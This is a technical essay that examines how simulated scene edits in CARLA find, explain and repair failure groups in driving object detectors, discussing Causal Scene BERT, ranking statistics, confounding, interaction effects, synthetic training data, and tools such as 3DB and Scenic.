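A later experiment by the same team casts more doubt on the order of the two trucks. They first changed a scene in one of nine ways taken from the ranking, then had the masked language model make a second edit of a different kind, 60,000 times in all. The Cola truck was the second edit in 355 cases and was harmful in 18.9% of them, about the same rate as the bicycles. The Cybertruck was harmful in less than 9% of its cases. These percentages are not directly comparable with the first ranking, because the first edit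 had already altered the weather or a vehicle's heading. But both trucks were added to scenes altered in the same ways, and the Cola truck looked much worse than the Cybertruck, the reverse of the AP result.

The AP test sets may exaggerate how hard the Cybertruck is to detect in ordinary traffic. They contain up to six Cybertrucks per scene, which can hide one another, whereas the search adds one at a time. But the Cola truck is also large, so occlusion can't fully explain the Cybertruck's difficulty.

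### Model-guided and random edits

Resnick and colleagues tested whether the masked language model was worth using. In each of the same 10,000 starting scenes, they changed the same property of the same object, but chose the new value at random. For example, if the model had turned a car into a bicycle, they turned that car into a random type of vehicle.

| Vehicle type | Harmful, model-guided | Harmful, random |
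|---|---|---|
| Diamondback bicycle | 24.4% of 123 | 15.8% of 152 |
| Gazelle bicycle | 18.9% of 122 | 18.7% of 171 |
| Crossbike bicycle | 16.5% of 121 | 19.0% of 126 |
| Kawasaki motorcycle | 6.5% of 92 | 6.6% of 121 |
| Cybertruck | 6.4% of 94 | 6.8% of 176 |
| Carla Cola truck | 6.0% of 198 | 8.1% of 210 |
| Citroen C3 | 1.6% of 188 | 3.5% of 197 |
| Mercedes | 1.0% of 206 | 3.8% of 183 |

Overall, 13.2% of the random edits moved the score by at least 0.2, compared with 10.2% of the model-guided ones. With 10,000 edits of each kind, a gap of even one percentage point would rarely occur by chance. Resnick's team suggest that random edits cause more failures because they produce scenes unlike the original traffic. Anyone screening the failures for realism would have about 300 more to check with random edits.

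Their plots of the harmful edits support part of this account. The headings in the harmful random edits were spread fairly evenly around the circle, while those in the harmful model-guided edits clustered around the headings that were common in the original scenes. Cloudiness showed a similar but weaker pattern. So the model did keep the edits closer to the traffic that CARLA generates. But nobody counted the implausible scenes in either set, so it is unclear whether the additional failures were implausible. A simple test would be to mix harmful edits from both methods and ask people, without telling them the source, which scenes could occur on a real road.

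Implausibility also explains the results for headings better than those for vehicle types. A random heading usually leaves a car askew in its lane, but a random vehicle type only replaces one road vehicle with another. Across the eight types in the table, 9.8% of random edits and 8.9% of model-guided edits were harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Resnick's team also criticise random edits for ranking the Cola truck above both the Cybertruck and the Kawasaki. But random edits separate the two trucks by only 1.3 points, with a margin of error of about five, so this order of the trucks is no more reliable than the opposite order in the first ranking. The two methods agree on the clear cases, with the three bicycles at the top and the two cars at the bottom. Random edits would have been enough, without the model, to show that this detector was bad at bicycles.

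The model's remaining advantage is that its harm rates reflect ordinary simulated traffic, but this appears to fade quickly. After a second edit, the headings had drifted from the original distribution, and Resnick concluded in his dissertation that further edits are probably no better than random ones for improving the detector.

### Ranking many groups at once

The published table shows 13 groups from a longer list, and the paper does not report how many groups passed the minimum of 20 edits. That number matters because the more groups a search ranks, the more will look bad by chance. Suppose a search ranks 100 headings with 20 edits each, and every heading has a true harm rate of 5%. About seven headings will still show three or more harmful edits, as the 178-degree heading did. There is also an 80% chance that at least one will show a harm rate of 20% or more, which is above the Gazelle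 bicycle's rate.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes the same danger in searches through tables of data, where small samples make harmless groups look like problems. *FreaAI* (2021) gives an example from a model tested on census records. The model's accuracy was 68.8% on one group of 122 people and 79.7% on another group of 8,538. The larger group was the more statistically significant weakness, even though its accuracy was higher, because chance has much less effect on a group that large. The bicycle ranking sorts by percentage alone, which does not account for group size and so favours small groups.

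The group that ranks first is especially likely to look worse than it is. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, especially when many others are close to it. The Diamondback may be an example. It ranked first initially, at 24.4%, but its rate was 15.8% with random edits and 18.3% in the later experiment with second edits, below the other two bicycles both times. Those experiments differed in other ways, so luck is not the only possible reason. The safest conclusion is that all three bicycles are hard for the detector, but we don't know which is hardest.

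One remedy is to widen the intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the groups. With 50 groups, each interval may miss the true rate only 0.1% of the time instead of 5%. The Diamondback's interval then runs from 14% to 39%, still far above the average of about 5%. The interval for the 178-degree heading runs from 3% to 52%, which is too wide to be of much use. The correction depends on the total number of groups ranked, including those left out of the published table.

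To judge how certain the order is, one can calculate an interval for each group's rank. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*, developed a method for this and applied it to social mobility in the United States. The ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones was fairly precise, but it became much less informative when they included every zone or divided the country into smaller areas. Splitting headings by single degrees also makes the ranking of the driving results less informative, and ranking ranges of 20 or 30 degrees would help. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers a method whose guarantee also holds for small samples.

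With a simulator, the engineers could address this more directly by testing the suspected groups again on new scenes. They would use the first 10,000 edits only to choose the suspects and set the cut-off. They would then generate new runs, make several hundred edits for each suspect, and calculate the rates from those edits alone, so that luck in the first batch could not affect the results. If the 178-degree heading were still harmful in 15% of 500 independent edits, its interval would shrink from 5–36% to about 12–18%. Zrnic and Fithian point out that splitting the data this way weakens the initial search when data are scarce, but in CARLA the engineers would need only more computing time.

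The AP test sets already served part of this purpose, since the bicycles and the headings were tested again on newly edited images. The sets could not serve it for the cut-off, because Resnick's team used them to choose that cut-off.

New scenes would not correct a flaw in the score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows mathematically that a choice can look good on separate data and still bring no benefit if the model used to evaluate it has the wrong form. Similarly, if Cloudy Dark ranked high because darkness lowers all the detector's confidence scores, it would rank high again in 10,000 new scenes, and its AP would still be good. The engineers would have to decide whether low confidence counts as a failure, which depends on the car's confidence cut-off.

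## Does a harmful edit show why the detector fails?

A harmful edit only partly shows why the detector fails. If swapping a car for a bicycle lowers the score, the swap caused the drop in that scene. But the swap changes several things at once, and the two images don't show which of those changes caused the drop.

### What one pair of images settles

Collected failures usually have several things in common. *VISLIX* (2025), a framework for examining groups of a vision model's errors, includes written explanations of why a detector makes mistakes about people, which list dim light, blur and occlusion together. All three may matter, but the list doesn't show which would have to change for the detector to succeed. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, make the same complaint about analyzing errors after the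 fact, and instead edit generated images one attribute at a time.

The underlying problem is confounding. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) defines a confounder as a variable that creates a spurious association between the things being measured. Suppose that most cyclists in a city ride at dusk, while cars drive all day. A detector that performs worse in poor light will then miss a larger share of bicycles than of cars, even if it detects both equally well in the same light.

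A before-and-after pair removes this problem because the light is the same in both images. A simulator can render the same street with the car and with the bicycle, so the score change δ is the effect of the swap in that scene. Medical researchers can rarely make this comparison. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains that a patient receives only one of two treatments at a given time, so researchers generally can't observe an individual effect and have to estimate averages.

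Comparing vehicle types across many scenes takes more care. The masked language model suits its replacements to the scene, so it may put bicycles on different streets from lorries. If it puts bicycles on quiet streets more often, their harm rate will look worse, because one bad box moves the average more in a scene with few objects. Random edits avoid this because the new type doesn't depend on the scene, just as treatment in a randomised trial doesn't depend on the patient. The three bicycles also ranked highest for harm with random edits, so where the model puts bicycles can't explain their rank.

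### One swap, several changes

Replacing a car with a bicycle changes the object's class, size and shape. It also uncovers part of the street behind the car, which can add ground-truth boxes. Resnick and colleagues concede that the exact cause of a failure is "still opaque" after an edit. They suggest that the detector might have performed worse after such a swap because the car had been hiding another vehicle.

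The invented scene with two cars shows how this could happen. Its products of confidence and IoU were 0.882 and 0.836, averaging to a score of 0.859. Suppose an edit turns the second car into a bicycle, which the detector finds fairly well, with a product of 0.70. The swap also uncovers a distant van, which the detector finds badly, with a product of 0.08. The new score is (0.882 + 0.70 + 0.08) ÷ 3 = 0.554, so δ is −0.305 and the edit counts against the bicycle. Without the van, δ would have been only −0.068.

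This is a milder form of the problem that made Resnick's team drop location edits, because the new vehicle still covers part of the area the old one covered. An engineer could measure the effect without rendering new images by excluding the uncovered objects and the boxes matched to them, then scoring both images again.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the general problem with an invented example about cholesterol. In it, one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease and another prevents it, but researchers measure only the total. A medium total gives an 80% chance of heart disease if the harmful kind is high and the protective kind is low, and a 10% chance if the reverse is true. A trial in which doctors set the total to medium would produce a single figure for the risk, with no sign that the figure depended on how they had reached that total.

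An edit in CARLA is more exact than this, because "Diamondback bicycle" always means the same 3D model. The result becomes ambiguous when someone restates it as "bicycles are hard" or "small vehicles are hard", since real bicycles vary and vehicles can be small in many ways. The replaced vehicle also adds ambiguity, because removing a lorry uncovers more of the street than removing a small car.

Researchers disagree about how much such ambiguity matters. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* rejects the claim that, because different ways of changing body mass index may have different effects, the index has no well-defined effect on mortality. For a detector, how much the ambiguity matters depends on the planned repair. An engineer who plans to collect more pictures of bicycles will capture their size, shape and usual surroundings together, and may not need to know which of these mattered. But if the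 detector fails on bicycles because they are small, it will also do badly on small or distant cars, and the new pictures may not help with those.

A harmless edit can also mislead. Lusvarghi and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car has no effect because the other still blocks the turn, so removing one object at a time would make both look irrelevant. When they instead add each car alone to an empty road, either one makes the turning car stop. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects one at a time in CARLA to find which ones affect a driving program, so its method is open to this problem. Likewise, if darkness and heavy rain are each enough to make a detector miss a bicycle, clearing the rain at night will leave the score unchanged, and the rain will look harmless.

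### Testing the proposed explanations

Resnick and colleagues write that, once they had the groups, they could "ascertain why our models failed". They say that bicycles are rare in nuScenes, that the detector seldom saw turning or oncoming cars, and that large vehicles cause labelling problems by hiding other objects. These hypotheses are plausible, but the team didn't test them with further edits.

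The explanation for bicycles is the least convincing, because the detector trained on CARLA images, which took only their camera settings and vehicle counts from nuScenes. The edit counts also raise some doubt. Model-guided edits should favour vehicle types common in the training scenes, yet each bicycle appeared in more of these edits (121 to 123) than the Kawasaki motorcycle (92), which was harmful much less often. The detector may handle the Kawasaki better because it looks like CARLA's other motorcycles, but the three bicycles also look alike.

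The detector may miss bicycles because they are small rather than because they were rare in training. In the team's experiment with second edits, the Isetta, a very small car, was harmful in 16.9% of 438 cases, not far below the bicycles at 18% to 21%. To test whether size explains the failure, an engineer could move an ordinary car away from the camera until its box is as large as the bicycle's. If the detector finds the distant car but misses the bicycle, small size isn't enough to explain the failure. Editing a test scene can't change how often bicycles appeared in training, so testing rarity requires retraining the detector with more or fewer of them while keeping the total number of images fixed.

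For headings, the first step would be to count how many visible cars in the training images were turning or oncoming. The team could have reported this, since the scene graphs record every vehicle's heading. The paper also doesn't say whether headings are measured from the test car or from the map, but it encodes a separate heading for the test car, which suggests the map. In that case, a car at 178 degrees faces the test car only if the test car is heading in roughly the opposite direction, at about 358 degrees.

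An engineer could check by turning one car through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, and repeating this on streets that run in other directions. If oncoming cars are hard to detect, the harmful heading will change with the direction of the street. If it stays near 178 degrees on the map, the cause is something else, perhaps the direction of the sunlight. Neither result would prove that rarity is the cause, because the front of a car might be harder to recognise however many examples the detector had been trained on.

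The trouble with large vehicles comes from the rule for true boxes, which drops an object once nearer things cover at least 80% of its box. If a lorry covers 75% of a parked car, the car still counts as an object to find, though little of it is visible. At 85% it no longer counts, and a detector that finds it anyway is marked as producing a false box. Either way, the lower score looks like a failure on the lorry. Repeating the swap where nothing stands behind the vehicle would test this. If the score still drops, the lorry itself is hard to detect. If it doesn't, the cause could be bad labels or a real difficulty with half-hidden cars, and people would have to draw the boxes on a sample of images to tell which.

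Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up of this kind in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, which studies detectors that look for whatever a text prompt describes. In each of 179 street photographs, they used an image generator to replace one object with a series of strange ones, always in the same place. They did this with four generator settings. Photographs with many misses under one setting also had many under the others, with correlations of about 0.90 to 0.96, so the type of object seemed to matter little. But since the object's position never changed, the difficulty could have come from the photograph as a whole or from that spot in it.

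The researchers then chose several photographs and made 2,000 versions of each, with objects at random places on the road. The detector's misses clustered in certain areas, even in photographs where it had previously found most objects. Photographs where it had previously done badly also contained areas where it did well. The clusters remained in another test where the added object was always a robot, which is good evidence that location mattered more than the kind of object. But moving an object also changes the background behind it and perhaps how well the generator blends it in, so these tests don't isolate the effect of position. The weak areas also differed between detectors and prompts.

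### When two causes act together

Some failures occur only when two causes are present together, so single edits can miss them. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of objects that a detector misses.

| | Day | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 20% | 55% |

By day, changing a car to a bicycle adds 18 points. For cars, darkness adds 8. If the two effects simply added up, the detector would miss 2 + 18 + 8 = 28% of bicycles in the dark. It misses 55%, and the extra 27 points are the interaction. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give the general formula,

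interaction = *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀

where *p*₁₁ is the rate with both factors present, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are the rates with one of them, and *p*₀₀ is the rate with neither. Here it gives 55 − 20 − 10 + 2 = 27.

The sign of the interaction depends on the scale. The daytime miss rate is 10 times as high for bicycles as for cars, and darkness multiplies the rate for cars by 5, so multiplying the effects predicts that the rate for bicycles in darkness is 50 times the daytime rate for cars. The actual rate is 27.5 times the daytime rate for cars, or 0.55 of the prediction, so the interaction is negative on this scale. VanderWeele and Knol show the same reversal in real data on lung cancer. Asbestos raised the risk from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.5% among smokers. The interaction is positive in percentage points (about 3) and negative in ratios (0.78). They note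 that if two factors both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales, so "interaction" means little unless one names the scale.

They favour points for deciding where to act, because removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. In the driving example, darkness causes 35 extra misses per 100 bicycles and 8 per 100 cars, so removing its effect would prevent more misses per bicycle than per car. The total benefit also depends on how many bicycles and cars are on the road. If there are 99 cars for every bicycle at night, darkness causes about 8 extra missed cars per 100 vehicles and only 0.35 extra missed bicycles, although a missed cyclist may well be in more danger.

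If every edit started from a car in daylight, single edits would reveal the 18 points from the bicycle and the 8 from darkness, but not the extra 27 from combining them. Causal Scene BERT's starting scenes had varied weather, so its figures for bicycles blend different conditions. If a quarter of the scenes in the invented example were dark, changing a car to a bicycle would add about 25 points on average, which is too high for day and too low for night. Splitting the results by weather would help, but the 123 Diamondback edits average only about eight per weather pattern across the 15 patterns. Even with 100 independent scenes for each of the four combinations of vehicle and lighting, the estimate of 27 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

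### Two edits in a row

Resnick's team also used their second edits, 60,000 in all, to look for harmful combinations. These are some of the pairs that most often lowered the original scene's score by at least 0.2, along with the highest-ranked pair whose first edit didn't change the weather.

| First edit | Second edit | Cases | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy Dark | Kawasaki motorcycle | 72 | 62.5% |
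| Sunny Puddles | Harley Davidson motorcycle | 91 | 61.5% |
| Sunny Puddles | Heading of 30 degrees | 53 | 60.4% |
| Sunny Puddles | Isetta | 121 | 58.7% |
| Sunny Puddles | Grand Tourer car | 129 | 56.6% |
| Cybertruck | Heading of 160 degrees | 63 | 41.3% |

Cloudy Dark alone was harmful in 19.4% of cases and the Kawasaki alone in 6.5%, which add up to about 26%. Together they were harmful in 62.5% of cases (95% interval 51% to 73%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even if luck helped put the pair at the top of a long list.

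But the gap doesn't prove an interaction, because the threshold alone can create a gap. Suppose darkness always lowers the score by 0.12 and a motorcycle always lowers it by another 0.12. Each edit alone falls short of the 0.2 drop that counts as harmful, but together they lower the score by 0.24. The share of harmful edits jumps from 0% to 100%, even though the effects on the score just add up.

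The results also aren't specific to motorcycles or to the dark. Sunny Puddles was harmful in only 5.4% of single edits, but in more than half of its cases when combined with the Grand Tourer, an ordinary car. The 112 highest-ranked pairs all started with a change of weather. Resnick and colleagues point out that these pairs were easier to select because only two weather patterns could come first. That might explain why there were many such cases, but not why so many were harmful. They write that they are not sure why the percentages are so high.

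The masked language model may have drifted away from realistic traffic, as the headings after a second edit suggest. But the team's plot of those headings leaves out the harmless edits, so it may partly show which headings are harmful in altered scenes rather than which headings the model proposed. Plotting all the proposed headings would settle this. It would also be surprising for a weather change to cause drift, because the scene generator chooses the weather at random, so a street switched to Cloudy Dark should be as ordinary as before.

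For each of these pairs, the team had already made three of the four images needed to measure an interaction: the original scene, the scene after the first edit, and the scene after both. The missing image has only the second edit, such as the Kawasaki in the original weather. With all four, they could apply VanderWeele and Knol's formula directly to the scores, without a threshold, and average the result over many scenes. A clearly negative average would show that the motorcycle and the dark weather together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

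## Does training on the discovered groups repair the detector?

Training on the discovered groups helps a lot within CARLA. When Resnick and colleagues added images of the groups to the training set, AP on bicycles rose from below 30 to above 50, with no loss on ordinary scenes. It is less clear how much of this gain came from knowing the groups, because adding scenes that scored badly for any reason also helped. These results don't show that the repair would work on real roads, but several teams have since trained detectors on synthetic driving images and tested them on real ones.

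### Adding group images

Resnick and colleagues started with their small Faster R-CNN and its 10,000 ordinary training images from Town03. They made the group images in the same way as their AP test sets, for example by turning several vehicles in a scene into the same bicycle. First they added equal numbers of images from five groups to the training set: the three bicycles, the Cybertruck and the Cola truck. AP rose on all five groups and held steady on ordinary scenes from both towns.

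They then added one group at a time to the training data. Each group's images helped most with that group, but they also raised AP on every other group and on ordinary scenes. Images of one bicycle helped more with the other bicycles than with the trucks, and truck images helped more with the other trucks than with the bicycles. Cloudy Dark images helped least, perhaps because the detector already had a good AP in that weather.

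On ordinary scenes, it took about 20,000 more ordinary images to match the effect of 250 group images. This ratio of 80 to 1 is less impressive than it sounds, because AP was by then rising so slowly with more ordinary data that even a small gain was equivalent to a great many images. If 20,000 images add one point of AP, a chance difference of half a point between two training runs would be equivalent to 10,000 images, and the team doesn't mention repeating these runs. The result for bicycles is more convincing. Adding Cybertrucks raised AP on the Diamondback more than any amount of ordinary data the team tried, and adding bicycles raised it even more.

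### Share, count and model size

The team repeated the experiment with 85,000 ordinary images instead of 10,000. The gains depended on the ratio of group images to ordinary ones, not just the number of group images. If 250 group images were enough with the smaller set, the same ratio would require 2,125 with the larger one.

The training schedule may explain this. Every model trained for 90,000 steps, however large its dataset, so the share of group images determined how often the detector saw one. Adding 250 group images to 10,000 ordinary ones gives them a 2.4% share, which falls to 0.3% with 85,000 ordinary images. If frequency matters, engineers could show the detector the same 250 images more often instead of collecting 2,125, at least until it began to memorise them. Resnick's team did not try this, but they cite earlier evidence that methods which give weak groups more weight do no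 better than standard training.

More ordinary data did little for the hard groups for the same reason, since it leaves their share unchanged. AP improved sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 ordinary images and slowly after that. Larger models didn't help much either. Ten versions of the detector, with 18 to 50 layers and up to five times the usual width, all still performed poorly on the hard groups after training on 85,000 images.

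The evidence about model size is weaker than the evidence about data. All ten versions started from scratch and used the same training settings, which the team blames for a dip in performance among the models. A large network might have done better with its own settings, or if it had already learned from millions of other images. The results also date from 2022 and cover only one family of detectors.

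### Why did the other groups improve?

Resnick and colleagues leave this question open. One possible explanation is that the training and test images for a vehicle type both contain several copies of the same vehicle, which is rare in ordinary traffic. Cybertruck images share this repetition with the Diamondback test, so training on one may help with the other. This would also fit the weak effect of Cloudy Dark images, in which the vehicles are unchanged, but it doesn't explain the gains on ordinary scenes.

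To check whether the gains across groups depend on having found a hard group, an engineer could turn the same vehicles into Mercedes cars, which the detector already finds easily, and add those images to the training data instead of the Cybertruck images. If AP on bicycles rose as much as it did with the Cybertrucks, finding a hard group probably contributed little to the gains.

The added images may also have helped the detector learn faster. None of the models had reached zero training error after 90,000 steps, so training longer on ordinary data alone might have narrowed the gap.

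### Collecting any scene with a low score

The strongest alternative to targeted data is to choose training scenes by the detector's score, which requires no edits or groups. Resnick and colleagues generated 150,000 ordinary scenes, scored the detector on each, and made four pools of scenes with scores below 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They drew 10,000 scenes from each pool and added them in stages to the original training set. The pool below 0.8 worked best, possibly because the scenes with the lowest scores contained few objects to learn from. The comparison with adding the five groups is below.

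| Test images | Low-score scenes | Five targeted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | Up to 43 AP | Above 50 AP |
| Two hard headings | High 50s | Low 50s |
| Citroen and Mercedes | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Ordinary scenes | About the same | About the same |

The comparison favors the targeted data on bicycles and puts it at a disadvantage on headings. The targeted training images contained the same bicycle models as the test, in scenes made by the same procedure, while the low-score pool contained bicycles only as often as they appeared in badly scored traffic. Resnick's team agree that the targeted data's lead on bicycles is unsurprising. The five groups included no headings, so the result for headings doesn't show that targeted data works badly for them. A fairer test would use hard scenes that resemble neither training set, such as ordinary traffic with a bicycle model the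 detector had never seen.

The rival method might also improve with a better way of scoring scenes. The current score apparently ignores objects that get no box, which may have kept some of the worst failures out of the pools. The 0.8 cutoff is also fairly high. A scene in which every box has a confidence of 0.89 and an IoU of 0.89 scores 0.79 and gets into the pool. The best pool may therefore have been ordinary traffic without the easiest scenes, but the team doesn't report how many of the 150,000 scenes qualified.

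In a simulator, where the correct boxes are free, I would expect many teams to try low-score collection first.

Targeted collection reduces the number of labels a team must pay for before it can score scenes from real recordings. Engineers who know the groups also know what to test after retraining. Without the search, Resnick's team would not have known to check the detector on bicycles.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

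Retraining and testing used the same 3D model of the Diamondback bicycle, so the detector may have learned to recognise this one object rather than bicycles in general. Real cameras also add blur and glare.

*Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) illustrates the risk by testing a recent detector on real images from roadside cameras. The detector's boxes had an average IoU of 0.799 when it was trained on everyday photographs, 0.538 when it was trained on 4,748 CARLA images, and 0.888 after further training that included 500 real roadside images. The comparison doesn't include a version trained on the 500 real images without CARLA, so it doesn't show whether the simulated images helped.

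### Synthetic training, real tests

More recent studies mix synthetic images into real training data and test on real images. Most use 3D detectors, which place boxes in space rather than on the image, so their scores cannot be compared with those from CARLA.

The most dramatic result is for trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide most of the vehicle from behind. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, had seen fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. They adapted a video generator to those few clips, made 500 synthetic clips, and added them to 50,000 real training clips. Recall on these trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while mAP on the regular test set was almost unchanged, at 66.7 before and 66.8 after. The tree-truck test had only 99 labelled boxes, which probably show a handful of trucks in successive frames. The result would be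 weaker evidence if any of those trucks had also been used to adapt the generator.

Gains are smaller for objects the detector can already recognize. *SynthDrive* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) inserted 3D models of rare objects into real street images. AP rose from 24.3 to 27.4 for folding A-frame signs and from 72.4 to 76.5 for warning tripods. In a separate test on nuScenes, AP rose by 4.4 points for motorcycles, but extra examples did not help construction vehicles, the weakest of the three classes reported, whose AP fell from 10.5 to 10.4.

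*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generated new versions of real clips in rain, snow, fog and darkness. With 2,000 real clips and half as many synthetic ones per training pass, vehicle AP in fog rose from 26.5 to 30.5. But AP across all conditions rose almost as much, from 29.9 to 33.2, so most of the benefit was not specific to fog. In a test with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, synthetic data raised AP on buses by more than two points but lowered it on cars by up to half a point.

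Ren and colleagues also added a small amount of targeted training data, but their model predicts the car's path instead of detecting objects. They added synthetic clips of pedestrians, cyclists and sharp left turns, making up no more than 2% of the training set. This cut the average error by 11% in scenes with vulnerable road users and by 7% in left turns, and left the error on general driving almost unchanged.

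A group can also be a place. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), one detector had an mAP of 40.0 in a target area after training on real images from elsewhere. Training with generated images of the area raised this by 11.0 points, and a second detector gained 5.2. Almost all the improvement was for objects more than 15 metres away.

### Does the targeting itself help?

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a loop that combines low-score collection with targeting. The program picks the 75 nuScenes validation scenes on which the detector does worst and notes the weakest classes in each. It matches each scene to 16 training scenes with a similar layout and similar motion of the car. An AI agent edits those training scenes by adding objects or changing the weather, and a generator turns them into labelled video. After retraining, the program looks for the detector's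 new weaknesses and repeats the process.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Regenerated copies of the training scenes | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Targeted edits, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.2 |
| Targeted edits, through round 3 | 0.48 | 46.0 |

Training on the targeted edits raised AP on bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, while training on the regenerated copies lowered AP on bicycles. The targeted edits improved the detector more with far fewer frames, so the amount of synthetic data can't explain the difference.

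However, Yao and colleagues used the same validation scenes to choose the targets and to compute the final scores. The agent never edited those scenes, but it tailored the training data to the detector's weaknesses on them. Choosing targets from half of the validation scenes and testing on the other half would avoid this problem. The regenerated copies are also a weak comparison, because they add no new objects. Yao and colleagues also ran the agent on randomly chosen scenes without naming weak classes. It inserted objects less often (in 34% of cases instead of 97%) and added fewer labelled boxes to the clips that received any (6.8 on average instead of 9.3). But they do not report how well a detector performed after training on those clips.

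Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that adding objects can help without any targeting. They put one object from each of ten classes into seven randomly selected nuScenes scenes, which gave them 420 synthetic images to add to 28,130 real ones. They also checked whether the gain survived longer training, because earlier studies had often trained the detector that used synthetic data for twice as long as the one that didn't. When both received the same amount of training, the advantage of the earlier methods disappeared.

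| Training length | Real only | With 420 simple insertions | With 420 generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The simple insertions paste a rendered object into the image, while the generated images also include effects such as shadows and reflections. With longer training, the gain from the generated images shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4, and the gain from simple insertions disappeared. Much of the early gain therefore came from faster learning, and the same may be true in CARLA. With triple the training, mAP fell from 44.5 with seven edited scenes to 43.6 with 35, so adding scenes didn't help.

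The average also obscures a loss on bicycles. With triple training, AP rose by 4.1 points on buses but fell by 1.5 on bicycles, from 45.4 to 43.9. This drop is larger than the 0.3-point variation in bicycle AP that Zeng and colleagues found when they inserted different objects, although they measured that variation only with standard training.

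## What changes when engineers specify the scene variations themselves?

Engineers who specify the variations themselves can test a specific suspicion quickly and include conditions that ordinary simulated traffic never contains. But they find only the failures within the ranges they wrote, and the failure rates they measure depend on those ranges. Causal Scene BERT used a masked language model to propose the new values, but in most of the tools below, people choose what may vary and by how much, and a program explores the possibilities.

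### Five steps in 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a general tool of this kind, built on the 3D graphics program Blender. An engineer uses it in five steps.

1. Collect 3D models of objects that the vision model should recognise, and environments to put them in.
2. List the changes to test, which Leclerc and colleagues call controls. Some act on the 3D scene before rendering, such as rotation, position and zoom. Others act on the finished picture, for example by adding noise.
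3. Choose a search policy, the rule that decides which combinations to render. A grid policy tries every combination of the listed values.
4. Load the vision model.
5. Run the search and look through the results on a dashboard, which displays the failures, the accuracy for each object, and averages over all objects and environments.

3DB comes with more than ten controls, and engineers can program others. It supports object detectors, but Leclerc and colleagues mostly tested an image classifier, which gives the whole picture one label instead of drawing boxes around objects. The classifier was ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

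Engineers can vary several controls together, which helps them find failures that have two causes. The classifier usually recognised an orange at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom in one sunny mountain setting. An engineer who varied the zoom against a single background would probably have missed this. Leclerc and colleagues picked the example from a grid of many zooms and backgrounds, so some of its severity may be due to chance. Rendering the same combination in new poses would show how much.

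The results of a search can also surprise the engineer who specified it. When Leclerc and colleagues put a coffee mug in 408 environments, the classifier did worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are common, and best among fields, mountains and open sky. Clutter is probably the reason, because accuracy fell as the number of background edges rose.

### A suspicion about coffee

The classifier also did worse on the mug when its interior was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the contents. They programmed a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran a grid search over viewpoints that showed the interior. One of the researchers took less than a day to get from the suspicion to the finished result.

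The classifier gave the mug the same label for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. With water or milk, its predictions shifted towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle".

The 20.7% figure is less striking than it sounds, because it depends on how many liquids the grid included. If each of 15 mixtures had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, the label would stay constant at about 21% of viewpoints. The classifier also recognised the mug in only 13.4% of easy views on a plain white background, so many of the changes may have been from one wrong label to another. The shift towards "coffee mug" when coffee was present is better evidence that the contents matter. To show that the training photographs caused this shift, someone would have to retrain the classifier on mugs with other contents.

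### Scenic and the car that looked like three

A list of controls works well for one object in front of a background, but street scenes need rules about how objects relate to each other. If a program places 12 cars uniformly at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduces a programming language for describing distributions of scenes.

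The shortest useful Scenic program creates two cars, one of which carries the camera. Anything the engineer leaves out gets a default, so each car appears at a random point on the road and faces along it. The engineer can replace a default with a range, such as 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera. The engineer can also add hard requirements, which every scene must meet, and soft ones, which at least a chosen share of scenes must meet. A "mutate" command adds small random changes to positions and headings, which turns one scene into many similar ones. To produce a scene, the software draws random values and starts again if they break a requirement. In Fremont and colleagues' tests, this took at most several hundred tries, or a few seconds.

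Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to investigate a single failure. They had trained a detector called SqueezeDet on 4,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one test image, which contained one car seen from behind at a slight angle, it detected three cars, so its precision was 33.3%. They wrote nine Scenic programs that each varied some features of this scene and kept the rest fixed, and generated 150 images from each program. If precision rises when a feature varies, the original value of that feature probably contributed to the failure.

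| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
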